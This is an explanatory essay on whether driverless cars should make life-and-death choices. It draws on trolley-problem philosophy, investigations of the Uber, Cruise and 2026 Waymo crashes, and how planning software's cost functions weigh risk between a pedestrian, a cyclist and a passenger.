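# Should Machines Make Life-and-Death Decisions, Such as Whether to Strike a Pedestrian?

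## What does it mean to let a machine decide who is struck?

A driverless car has an automated system that does all the driving, so no human has to watch the road. Such cars already carry passengers through several large cities, and like any car they can injure or kill. Most of their software's decisions, such as when to pull out or how much room to leave a bicycle, hurt nobody. Occasionally, though, every path open to the car puts somebody at risk, and the software selects one without a person making the choice at that moment. Autonomous weapons raise a comparable issue because they select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers disagree about whether machines should have this power.

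A driverless car carries one passenger along a city street at 50 km/h. A cyclist rides in the lane to its left. Twelve metres ahead, a pedestrian steps off the kerb on the right. Even if the brakes act at once, the car needs about 14 metres to stop when braking hard on dry tarmac (at 7 metres per second squared). If the pedestrian does not move and the car stays in its lane, the car will hit the pedestrian at 18 km/h or more. Steering left would probably avoid the pedestrian but might hit the cyclist. Steering right would take the car over the kerb and into a lamp post, at some risk to the passenger. The pedestrian may jump back, the cyclist may swerve, and the tyres may grip better or worse than the software predicts, so no path is certain to miss everyone.

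Close calls with some of these features happen on real streets. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen in a crosswalk, though Waymo maintains that the car would not have hit her.

### Malfunction and decision

Different events could lead to the same collision with the pedestrian. Suppose a brake line bursts, and the software detects the pedestrian and commands full braking, but the car does not slow. A malfunction causes this collision, and neither a person nor the software selects it. In a malfunction, a part or program fails to do what its specification says it should. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out the standard vocabulary for automated driving, similarly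 defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the system from performing "at full capability according to design intention".

Suppose the brakes work but the software classifies the pedestrian as a shadow, so the car holds its speed. Whether this counts as a malfunction depends on the specification. If it required the software to recognise any adult at twelve metres in daylight, the software failed. If it required recognition in 99.9 per cent of such encounters, the software could miss one pedestrian and still meet the specification. The car industry has separate standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for the two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or by a system that does not perform well enough.

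The shadow case may also contain a decision, though people dispute whose it is. Engineers choose how much evidence the software needs before it treats a faint shape as a person. Lowering that threshold makes the car miss fewer people but brake for more shadows, which invites rear-end collisions. One could say that whoever set the threshold decided how to distribute the danger, and that the machine merely made an error. One could also say that the software selected "carry on" when it might have selected "brake", and that this changed who was likely to get hurt. The same dispute arises over real crashes, where the details are messier.

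The dispute does not arise if the sensors pick out the pedestrian, the cyclist and the lamp post, and every part works. The planner, the part of the driving system that selects the path and speed, compares the available paths and takes the one to the left, which reduces the danger to the pedestrian and increases the danger to the cyclist. This is plainly a harm-relevant decision, meaning a selection among available actions that changes who is likely to get hurt, or how badly. The definition deliberately does not require thought or intention inside the machine, or that anybody dies. Passing half a metre closer to a cyclist to get round a parked van is also a harm-relevant decision, at much lower stakes, and a car in traffic makes many like it in a day.

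### Who selects the action, and when

Letting a machine make such decisions is a form of delegation. People arrange for a machine to choose an action that people would otherwise have chosen, and no person approves the choice at the time. Delegation comes in degrees, which are easiest to see by comparing cars with different equipment on the same street.

In a car without automation, a person does all of what SAE International calls the "dynamic driving task": steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. At 14 metres a second, the driver has less than a second before reaching the pedestrian, so the response will be closer to a reflex than to a considered judgement, but the driver still chooses it at that moment.

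Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent. Fleet Maintenance's *NHTSA finalizes emergency braking rule for cars and light trucks* quotes the definition given by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, under which the system applies the brakes if the driver has not done so, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. NHTSA requires new cars and light trucks to have the system by September 2029, including a version that responds to pedestrians. For an instant, a machine selects an action that no person has approved. The delegation is narrow, because the system can do little except brake harder and has almost no means of moving danger from a pedestrian to a cyclist. SAE International leaves emergency braking out of its scale of driving automation, reasoning that a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role.

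A supervised driving system steers and brakes continuously, while a human must watch the road and remains the driver. This is Level 2 on SAE International's scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The scale assigns roles by design, regardless of what people actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. When a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, the system selects the swerve, and the human could in principle overrule it but has only a fraction of a second to do so. The human nominally approves each action by not intervening, but with so little time to intervene, this barely counts as approval, and the decision is in effect delegated to the system.

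At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the person in the seat may stop watching but must be ready to take over on request. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request, but the pedestrian case doesn't allow that much time. A driverless car, at Level 4 or 5, needs nobody to take over. Level 4 works only within limits, such as a mapped city centre, while Level 5 has no such limits. If something breaks, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. The people on board are passengers, and the system chooses the car's every movement between pick-up and drop-off. People still handle the strategic part of driving, which is deciding whether, when and where to send the car.

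People also shape the driverless car's behavior much earlier. Engineers decide how much clearance to give a cyclist and whether the car may ever leave its lane to avoid a collision. The company chooses the streets and weather in which its cars operate, and regulators set limits on both. Together these choices form a general policy, which people have time to think through. The machine then applies that policy to specific situations that none of them had in front of them when they made it.

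Where the policy clearly covers the situation, the machine does little more than carry out a human decision. If the rule is "never enter an occupied lane", the engineers have in effect already ruled out swerving towards the cyclist. But a policy may not cover every situation, and its rules can conflict. Nobody may ever have considered a pedestrian, a cyclist and a lamp post at these particular distances. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars have kept meeting situations they have no script to handle as the company has spread to 15 US cities. In such situations, the machine's calculation selects the outcome using a method that people chose. Similarly, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may have set the area and type of target without knowing which vehicle the weapon will pick. Whether such a selection is the machine's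 own action in a fuller sense depends on what one thinks agency requires.

### The trolley problem

Philosophers argued about vehicles that cannot avoid hitting someone long before software drove any. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the track he chooses will be killed. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people. Most people would say the driver should steer towards the one man, but most would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed.

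Thomson (1976) named the trolley problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*. The term now refers to a family of thought experiments about whether to let several people die or cause one death to save them. The difficulty is explaining why people's verdicts differ from one case to the next.

Foot's explanation relies on a distinction between the negative duty not to injure people and the positive duty to help them. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so two negative duties conflict and he should "do the least injury he can". The judge would have to injure someone to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

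Much of this rests on the distinction between killing and letting die. Roughly, a person kills someone by causing their death, and lets someone die by failing to prevent a death whose cause is already under way. In *The Trolley Problem*, a collection introduced by Lillehammer, Fiona Woollard treats this as one case of the wider distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Other things being equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

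The distinction between killing and letting die does not depend on whether anybody moves. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, compared Foot's driver with a passer-by who finds the driver unconscious and a switch within reach. If the passer-by does nothing, five people die but he has killed nobody. If the driver does nothing, he kills the five by driving his trolley into them, even though this consists in "just sitting there, doing nothing". Thomson then thought that the passer-by may throw the switch, which is a problem for the view that killing one is worse than letting five die. In 2008 she changed her mind and argued that he may not. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, and Graham, in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, both resist this change.

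A driverless car is more like the driver in this comparison than the passer-by. Kamm quotes an example from Thomson's 2008 article in which a motorist's brakes fail with five people ahead. A motorist who simply lets go of the wheel and runs them down cannot plausibly claim to have let them die. If that is right, a driverless car that holds its lane and hits a pedestrian has not just let the pedestrian die either, and a policy of never swerving needs a defence as much as any other. The engineers are harder to place because, unlike both the driver and the passer-by, they are nowhere near the street when the car hits someone. But Thomson also pointed out that the trolley driver, unlike the passer-by, is charged by the company with protecting his passengers and anyone else the trolley might harm. People who build and run driverless cars have taken on something like that responsibility.

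The motorist in the 2008 example could also steer so as to kill only himself. Thomson came to believe that someone who wants to do a good deed, and could take on the harm it involves personally, may not impose that harm on another person instead. A driverless car has no driver to make that sacrifice, so steering into the lamp post harms a passenger instead.

Saving the greater number is not always permissible, even for a driver. A surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to provide organs for five others, and Kamm judges that a trolley driver may not topple a man off a bridge to block the trolley, even when the alternative is to run over five. A natural explanation is that these rescues use the victim's body, while the lone workman's death contributes nothing to saving the five. Thomson considered a similar test, which asks whether the rescue would still have worked if the one person had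 vanished beforehand. She thought it too simple, but the idea that using a person is worse than endangering one as a side effect has lasted.

Trolley stories also fix their outcomes in advance, while outcomes on real streets are uncertain. This is one reason people dispute how well the stories apply to driving. Foot remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and survive. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, also in Lillehammer's collection, try to account for this uncertainty by treating exposure to risk as a kind of harm in itself. Innocent people have a right not to be put at risk, they argue, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. On that view, the cyclist has a complaint if the car swerves toward them, even if it misses.

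### What machine ethics asks

Machine ethics studies how to make machines behave morally. The term goes back to a 1987 article in *AI Magazine* by the journalist Mitchell Waldrop, who argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to. Until the 2000s the subject appeared mainly in science fiction. In 2005 researchers held a first symposium on putting ethics into working systems. The philosopher James Moor distinguished machines designed to avoid bad outcomes from machines that reason explicitly about ethics, a distinction that suits cars well. Emergency braking fits the first category, while a planner that weighs a pedestrian's risk against a cyclist's is at least a step towards the second. Once cars began to drive themselves, it seemed that engineers might have to program a response to the tram driver's predicament.

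The car on the city street raises two questions: what the machine should choose (the lane, the cyclist or the lamp post) and on what grounds, and whether a machine should be the one choosing. Trolley cases are mostly used to help answer the first question, but they also bear on the second. Kamm likens the moral philosopher to a detective who asks who did it and how it was done, and the long argument over the driver and the passer-by in trolley cases is about whether the identity of the agent changes what is permissible. If it does for people, it might for machines, so a swerve that is acceptable from a human driver could be objectionable from planning software, or the other way round. Answering one question also doesn't settle the other. A person may be sure that the car should brake in its lane and still object to software making that choice, while someone who welcomes driverless cars because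 they might save lives can think that a particular company's cars treat cyclists unfairly.

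## When a driverless car hits someone, is it a malfunction or a decision?

Asking what a machine should choose, or whether it should be the one choosing, assumes that the machine makes a choice. After a crash, it can be hard to establish whether the car chose anything.

Two tests help to tell malfunctions from decisions. Under the specification test, a crash involved a malfunction if any part of the car, including its software, did not meet its specification. The representation test is whether the system represented a person as being at risk when it selected its action. A system represents a person if its internal model of the street contains something it handles as a person or possible person, and it represents that person as being at risk if it also predicts that they may get hurt. None of this requires understanding or concern, and investigators can often check for it in a car's logs.

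A decision that affects who gets hurt is easiest to recognise when every part of the car worked and the system's model of its surroundings included the person in danger. But the car's choice of action can change who gets hurt even when the model includes no people, and these cases account for most of the difficulty in telling a decision from a malfunction.

### Two deaths in factories

Machines killed people at work long before they could detect anyone. In January 1979 Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the automated retrieval system was working badly. One of the system's arms struck him on the head and killed him. In July 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, climbed over the safety fence around a robot that needed attention instead of opening the gate, which would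 have cut the power. He had not shut the robot down completely, and its arm pushed him into a nearby machine, killing him.

The specification test gives a somewhat mixed answer for Williams. A fault in the retrieval system led him into the rack, but the arm that hit him was making the kind of movement it was built to make. In Urada's case, the robot seems to have kept working as normal. The representation test gives a clearer answer because neither machine could detect that a person was there. Neither could therefore take a person into account in selecting its movement, and it would be odd to say that either decided to kill.

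Safety in these factories depended on keeping people and moving arms apart. Nobody can fence off a city street in the same way, so a driverless car has to find the people around it and predict where they will go. It can make mistakes in both tasks that the factory robots could not, because they never attempted either.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's system did all the driving along a mapped route, while a human operator behind the wheel was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

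| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; no path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the left lane |
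| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer round; one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |
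| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The problem was how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's recent positions with a goal typical of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving with the traffic.

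Even the right classification might not have been enough. For someone away from a crosswalk, the software could predict a crossing only from their measured speed, and only after tracking them continuously as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered them.

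When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, its emergency rule applied. Uber defined an emergency as a crash that could be avoided only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by braking that came on more abruptly than a set limit. The software then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator when the second began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. Uber said it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

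The SUV could brake harder than the limit allowed. Police calculated that it could have decelerated at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that stretch of road. Based on the recorded speeds, it was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and braking that hard would have stopped it in about 21 metres, ignoring the brief time the brakes take to engage.

The Volvo also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled this whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

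So in an emergency almost everything depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. It also criticised Uber for cutting the crew from two operators to one, and for rarely checking what operators were doing, although it had the means to.

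Under the specification test, a delay that engineers chose is not a malfunction. Investigators found no relevant mechanical defect, and the driving system logged no sensor or system failure. The braking delay lasted exactly as long as Uber intended, and Uber had deliberately turned off the car's factory automatic braking. Uber's design also made the operator responsible for avoiding people in emergencies, which answers the objection that the software failed in an obvious, if unwritten, duty to avoid them. The operator's inattention was a human failure, not the failure of a part or program. And if every harmful outcome breached an unwritten specification, the test would classify every crash as a malfunction, which would make it useless.

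Uber's response to the crash supports this reading, because the company changed what the car was supposed to do. The revised software kept an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, and braked as hard as the limits allowed even when it could only soften a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

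The result of the representation test depends on the moment it is applied. For about four seconds, the software predicted no conflict between Herzberg and the SUV, which continued at about 45 mph, and it represented nobody as being at risk. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it represented a bicycle as directly in the SUV's path and predicted an imminent collision. The NTSB describes the software's categories as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", so "bicycle" presumably meant a bicycle with a person on it. If so, the software represented a person as about to be hit, though it misclassified her as a cyclist, and then followed a rule that kept it from braking hard.

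That rule left the software few choices. The people who wrote it had weighed the danger of braking hard for nothing against the danger of braking too late for a real person. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in software still under development, but it found that ruling out emergency braking once a crash had become unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

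### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mainly of what Cruise had told regulators, and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) builds a single timeline from the two.

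The cars had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it changed, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and the woman then entered the crosswalk against the signal. Cruise's software detected her and predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane. She cleared that lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility.

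The Nissan hit the pedestrian at nearly 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car's software then tracked her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Exponent's analysis, the car would have missed her if it had braked at that instant. The software sent its braking command about half a second later, and the car had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

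The car stopped in less than two seconds. Its collision detection software had wrongly registered a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond to that by pulling over out of traffic. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early only because a wheel began to spin against her trapped body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

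The accounts differ on whether anything malfunctioned. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, but Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a filing with NHTSA, described a defect in all 950 of its driverless systems. After certain collisions, the software might pull over when it should stay where it was. Both accounts can be true, because a defect can lie in the design itself, and every car built to that design will then have it. Koopman calls such cases "functional insufficiencies", an engineering term, and they fall under ISO's standard on intended functionality.

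An error in the car's map does look like a malfunction in the narrower sense, since a map that puts a lane in the wrong place has presumably failed its specification. Cruise said the error kept the car from recognizing that it was already in the outermost lane and contributed to its attempt to pull over, but did not consider it a leading cause. Koopman argues that any such system has to cope with mapping errors because they are inevitable.

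Cruise and its regulator, NHTSA, also described the first impact as unavoidable. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed its inquiry into Cruise, stated that in each of five collisions with pedestrians the car took avoiding action but could not avoid the collision. These statements seem to conflict with Exponent's finding that braking half a second sooner would have prevented contact. They are consistent with it if "could not" means that the car could not avoid her with the software it had, which leaves open whether the software should have been better.

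The representation test must be applied to each of the car's selections separately. As the car accelerated towards the crosswalk, its software correctly represented a person and selected a speed based on the prediction that she would be gone. Koopman points out that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Selecting that speed was the clearest harm-relevant decision in the sequence, although nobody was hurt at that point. By the time the car braked, its software had stopped tracking her reliably as a pedestrian. It had detected an occupied patch of road and braked on the presumption that the obstacle might be a vulnerable road user, which is enough to pass the test.

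The pullover is harder to classify. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs without classifying or tracking them. So the car had evidence that a person was trapped, but that evidence did not affect which manoeuvre the software chose. The system represented her in a weak sense if "the system" includes everything the sensors recorded, but not if it means only the model the software used to choose its response.

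### Three crashes in 2026

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with no one on board struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

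Waymo said that its system detected the child as soon as she emerged, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports the company's view that the car performed exactly as planned. If both claims are right, the case passes the two tests, since every part worked and the software selected braking because it represented a child in danger. There is no sign that braking shifted the danger to anyone else.

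The regulator is investigating the plan itself, so it is not enough that the car performed as planned. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car had used appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The inquiry will also examine the system's "intended behavior" in such places. The speed limit was 25 mph where the crash happened, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 mph, 3.2 metres from 15 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph. The software's most important choice may have been how fast to pass a line of cars outside a school, and it made that choice before there was any particular child to detect. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its summary in March 2026, and no later finding from either agency has come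 to light.

There is much less public evidence about a death in Vallejo, California, on 22 October 2026. A Tesla struck a 71-year-old man who was reportedly trying to cross a freeway on foot at about 2:35 a.m. The 26-year-old driver said he was using Tesla's supervised driving system, sold as "Full Self-Driving".

The California Highway Patrol, whose officers watched the dash-cam video, stated that the Tesla braked and steered left "in an effort to avoid the pedestrian" before its right front hit him (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). The statement is therefore accurate about how the car moved, but it leaves open whether the driver or the software made the effort. The only public evidence that the software was in use is the driver's account. If the software braked and steered, it had detected something in the road, quite possibly a person,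 but if the driver did, the software may have detected nothing. The car's data on pedal and steering inputs could settle this, along with the list of objects the software was tracking. Until someone publishes them, neither test gives a result.

In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo's software chose an action that endangered him. A parked van in the same place might have harmed him just as much. The Cruise crash also began when another car threw a pedestrian towards a driverless one, but there the software had time to brake and then chose to move off again. The Waymo's logs would show whether its software had a similar opportunity.

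### Has a car knowingly traded one person's safety for another's?

No publicly documented crash seems to match the one philosophers usually imagine, in which software compares the danger to two people and selects which of them to hit. The closest things in these investigations are small adjustments. The Cruise car moved slightly to the right within its lane 4.6 seconds before impact, which Exponent thought might have been because of the pedestrian standing in the next lane. Uber's software briefly planned to pass Herzberg on the right. Cars make many such moves on any trip, each bringing them closer to whatever is on the other side, but neither investigation found that the software weighed one person against another.

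This is weak evidence that such trades do not occur. Investigators would need to know which paths the planner rejected and how it scored them to recognise one, and published reports seldom include this. The NTSB's table for the Uber crash covers what the software predicted and did. Cruise released Exponent's analysis with confidential business information removed. NHTSA's review of Cruise covered 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, but the agency did not state in its closing notice whether avoiding a pedestrian ever put somebody else at risk. If a car swerved away from a pedestrian and clipped a cyclist, the public record might show only that it hit a cyclist.

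Misperception is far better documented. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, reviewed US crash reports and Californian records of human drivers taking over from test systems, and found that perception and classification errors were the main kind of technical failure. The paper contains careless errors, such as dating the Uber crash to October 2018, so its ranking should carry limited weight on its own. But the Uber and Cruise investigations, which are much more detailed, support the same conclusion.

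### Where the two tests fail

The tests work well in extreme cases, such as a burst brake line or a planner that steers towards a cyclist it has correctly detected. They also separate the claim that a car worked as planned from the claim that the plan was good. Company statements tend to conflate the two.

They work poorly when a system misperceives something while working as designed, the category that matters most in the crashes investigators have examined closely. A specification can state the pressure a brake line must withstand, but nobody can write down in advance how a classifier trained on millions of images should label every person the car encounters. A required success rate is easier to state, but missing one pedestrian, as in the shadow case, rarely puts the system below that rate. Companies also write most of these specifications themselves and seldom publish them, so a company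 that sets low requirements for its software will have few malfunctions to report.

A different weakness of the representation test is that it excuses software for detecting less. Suppose two cars approach someone crossing the road at night. One classifies her correctly and follows a rule against hard braking, while the other never detects her. Both hit her at the same speed. Only the first car's model included a person at risk when the car chose its action, so only the first seems to have made a decision about her. Yet few people would prefer to meet the second car. If the public judged decisions more harshly than errors, a manufacturer could improve its reputation by building software that detected less.

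Representation also comes in degrees. Perception software commonly works with probabilities, and might give a shape a 30 per cent chance of being a person. Whether that counts as representing someone depends on the threshold the engineers set. The labels "bicycle" in Tempe and "occupied space" in San Francisco were both partial successes at detecting a human being.

It helps to apply the representation test to the designers as well as the machine. Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks, but the people who trained its operators expected this and knew of the general danger well before the software detected Herzberg. The software's selection to continue still changed what happened to her, so it was a harm-relevant decision, though the software made it without registering whom it endangered. Designers had already decided what the software would do when its classifications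 kept changing, so that part of the outcome came from a human policy about error.

Developers can change such a policy even where they cannot yet improve the car's perception. Koopman argues that, given its recent evidence of a struck pedestrian, the Cruise car should have needed a remote human operator's permission before moving again. Cruise's operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over.

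## How does a driving system choose between ways of causing harm?

Unlike most crash reports, research papers on planners show how the software scores each path, and some specify how much weight one person's risk should get relative to another's. Readers can use them to trace a choice between the pedestrian, the cyclist and the passenger from the sensors to the steering.

### From sensors to steering

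Many driving systems work in steps, which *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) lists as perception, classification, prediction and path planning. On the city street, cameras, radar and laser sensors detect shapes and their distances. The software classifies each shape as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a lamp post. It then predicts where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. Because the pedestrian might walk on, freeze or jump back, the prediction covers a range of positions, some more likely than others.

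The planner generates candidate paths, each with a speed for every point along it. One might be full braking in the lane, another braking while edging half a metre to the left, and another a full swerve. The planner drops any path the car could not physically follow, scores the rest with a formula called a cost function, and selects the path with the lowest score. The car follows that path for a fraction of a second, then the planner repeats the process with new sensor readings, so the car can abandon a swerve halfway through if the pedestrian jumps back.

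Engineers can rule out swerving from the start by preventing the planner from generating any path that leaves the lane. Otherwise, the planner uses its cost function to compare the danger to one person with the danger to another.

### Putting numbers on danger

Planners usually compare dangers by risk, defined for each person as the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm it would do. Severity ranges from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible injury). The figures below are invented, and they omit the lamp post to limit the comparison to two paths.

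| | Braking in lane | Swerving left |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 |
| Passenger | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 |
| Total risk | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.12 | 0.07 |

If the car brakes in its lane, it has a one in five chance of hitting the pedestrian, and the passenger faces a small risk from that collision or from a car behind. Swerving removes most of the danger to the pedestrian, but it creates a one in ten chance of hitting the cyclist and somewhat increases the risk to the passenger.

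A simple cost function multiplies each person's risk by a weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, the planner minimises total risk, so it brakes, because the total is 0.13 for braking and 0.14 for swerving. A planner that protects the worst-off person compares the highest individual risks instead. It swerves, because the highest risk is 0.07 for swerving and 0.12, borne by the pedestrian, for braking. A third kind of rule caps the risk that anyone may bear. A cap of 0.10 rules out braking and leaves swerving as the only option.

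So three defensible rules lead to two different choices with the same sensors and predictions. The weights also affect the choice. If the passenger's weight is zero, perhaps because the passenger chose to travel by car and the other two did not, braking scores 0.12 and swerving 0.10, so the planner swerves even under the rule that minimises the total.

Small errors in prediction can have the same effect. If the chance of hitting the cyclist were 8 per cent rather than 10, the total for swerving would fall to 0.126 and the equal-weight planner would swerve. No existing system can predict a stranger's next step that precisely. When two paths have such close scores, the choice between them may depend more on prediction errors than on anyone's moral view.

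### Five principles in one planner

This approach owes much to *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022). The researchers built a planner at the Technical University of Munich and released its code. A European Commission expert group had recommended treating crash dilemmas as extreme cases of ordinary risk management, and the researchers wanted a planner that would manage risk in all traffic, whether or not a crash was close.

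Their planner estimates severity from physics. In a collision, the lighter party's speed changes more. If an 1,800-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 18 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 17 km/h and the car's by less than 1 km/h. A formula fitted to US crash records uses that change and the part of the vehicle involved to estimate the probability of serious injury. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for people on foot or on bicycles. It does not use age, sex or other personal traits, which ethics committees and the law in many countries would exclude anyway.

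To estimate the probability of a collision, the planner uses a neural network that predicts how other road users will move and how uncertain each prediction is. It calculates the risk to each person at every moment along a path and keeps the highest value. It then applies five principles.

A maximum acceptable risk works like the cap in the street example. If any paths stay under the limit, the planner scores only those. With a cap of 0.05, both braking and swerving would be too risky, so the planner would ignore comfort and travel time and score both paths on risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues could not set the limit at zero, because a car allowed no risk would never move.

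Two other principles are based on the risks to everyone involved. One minimises the average risk, which narrowly favours braking. The other promotes equality by minimising the average difference between people's risks, which favours swerving. That difference is 0.08 for braking, because the danger is concentrated on the pedestrian, and about 0.03 for swerving, which spreads the danger out.

The researchers also give priority to the worst-off, but their planner compares the greatest harm each action could cause anyone, regardless of how likely that harm is. In the street example, the greatest harm is 0.60 for the pedestrian if the car brakes and 0.70 for the cyclist if it swerves, so the planner selects braking. Comparing the highest risks selected swerving. Two cars designed to protect the worst-off person could therefore act differently in the same situation.

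Ignoring probability would let very unlikely injuries dominate every decision, so the researchers raise the harm figure to a power, which shrinks it. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to average risk, equality and greatest harm. It brakes if the power is 7 and swerves if it is 8, though it is hard to think of a moral reason for preferring 8 to 7.

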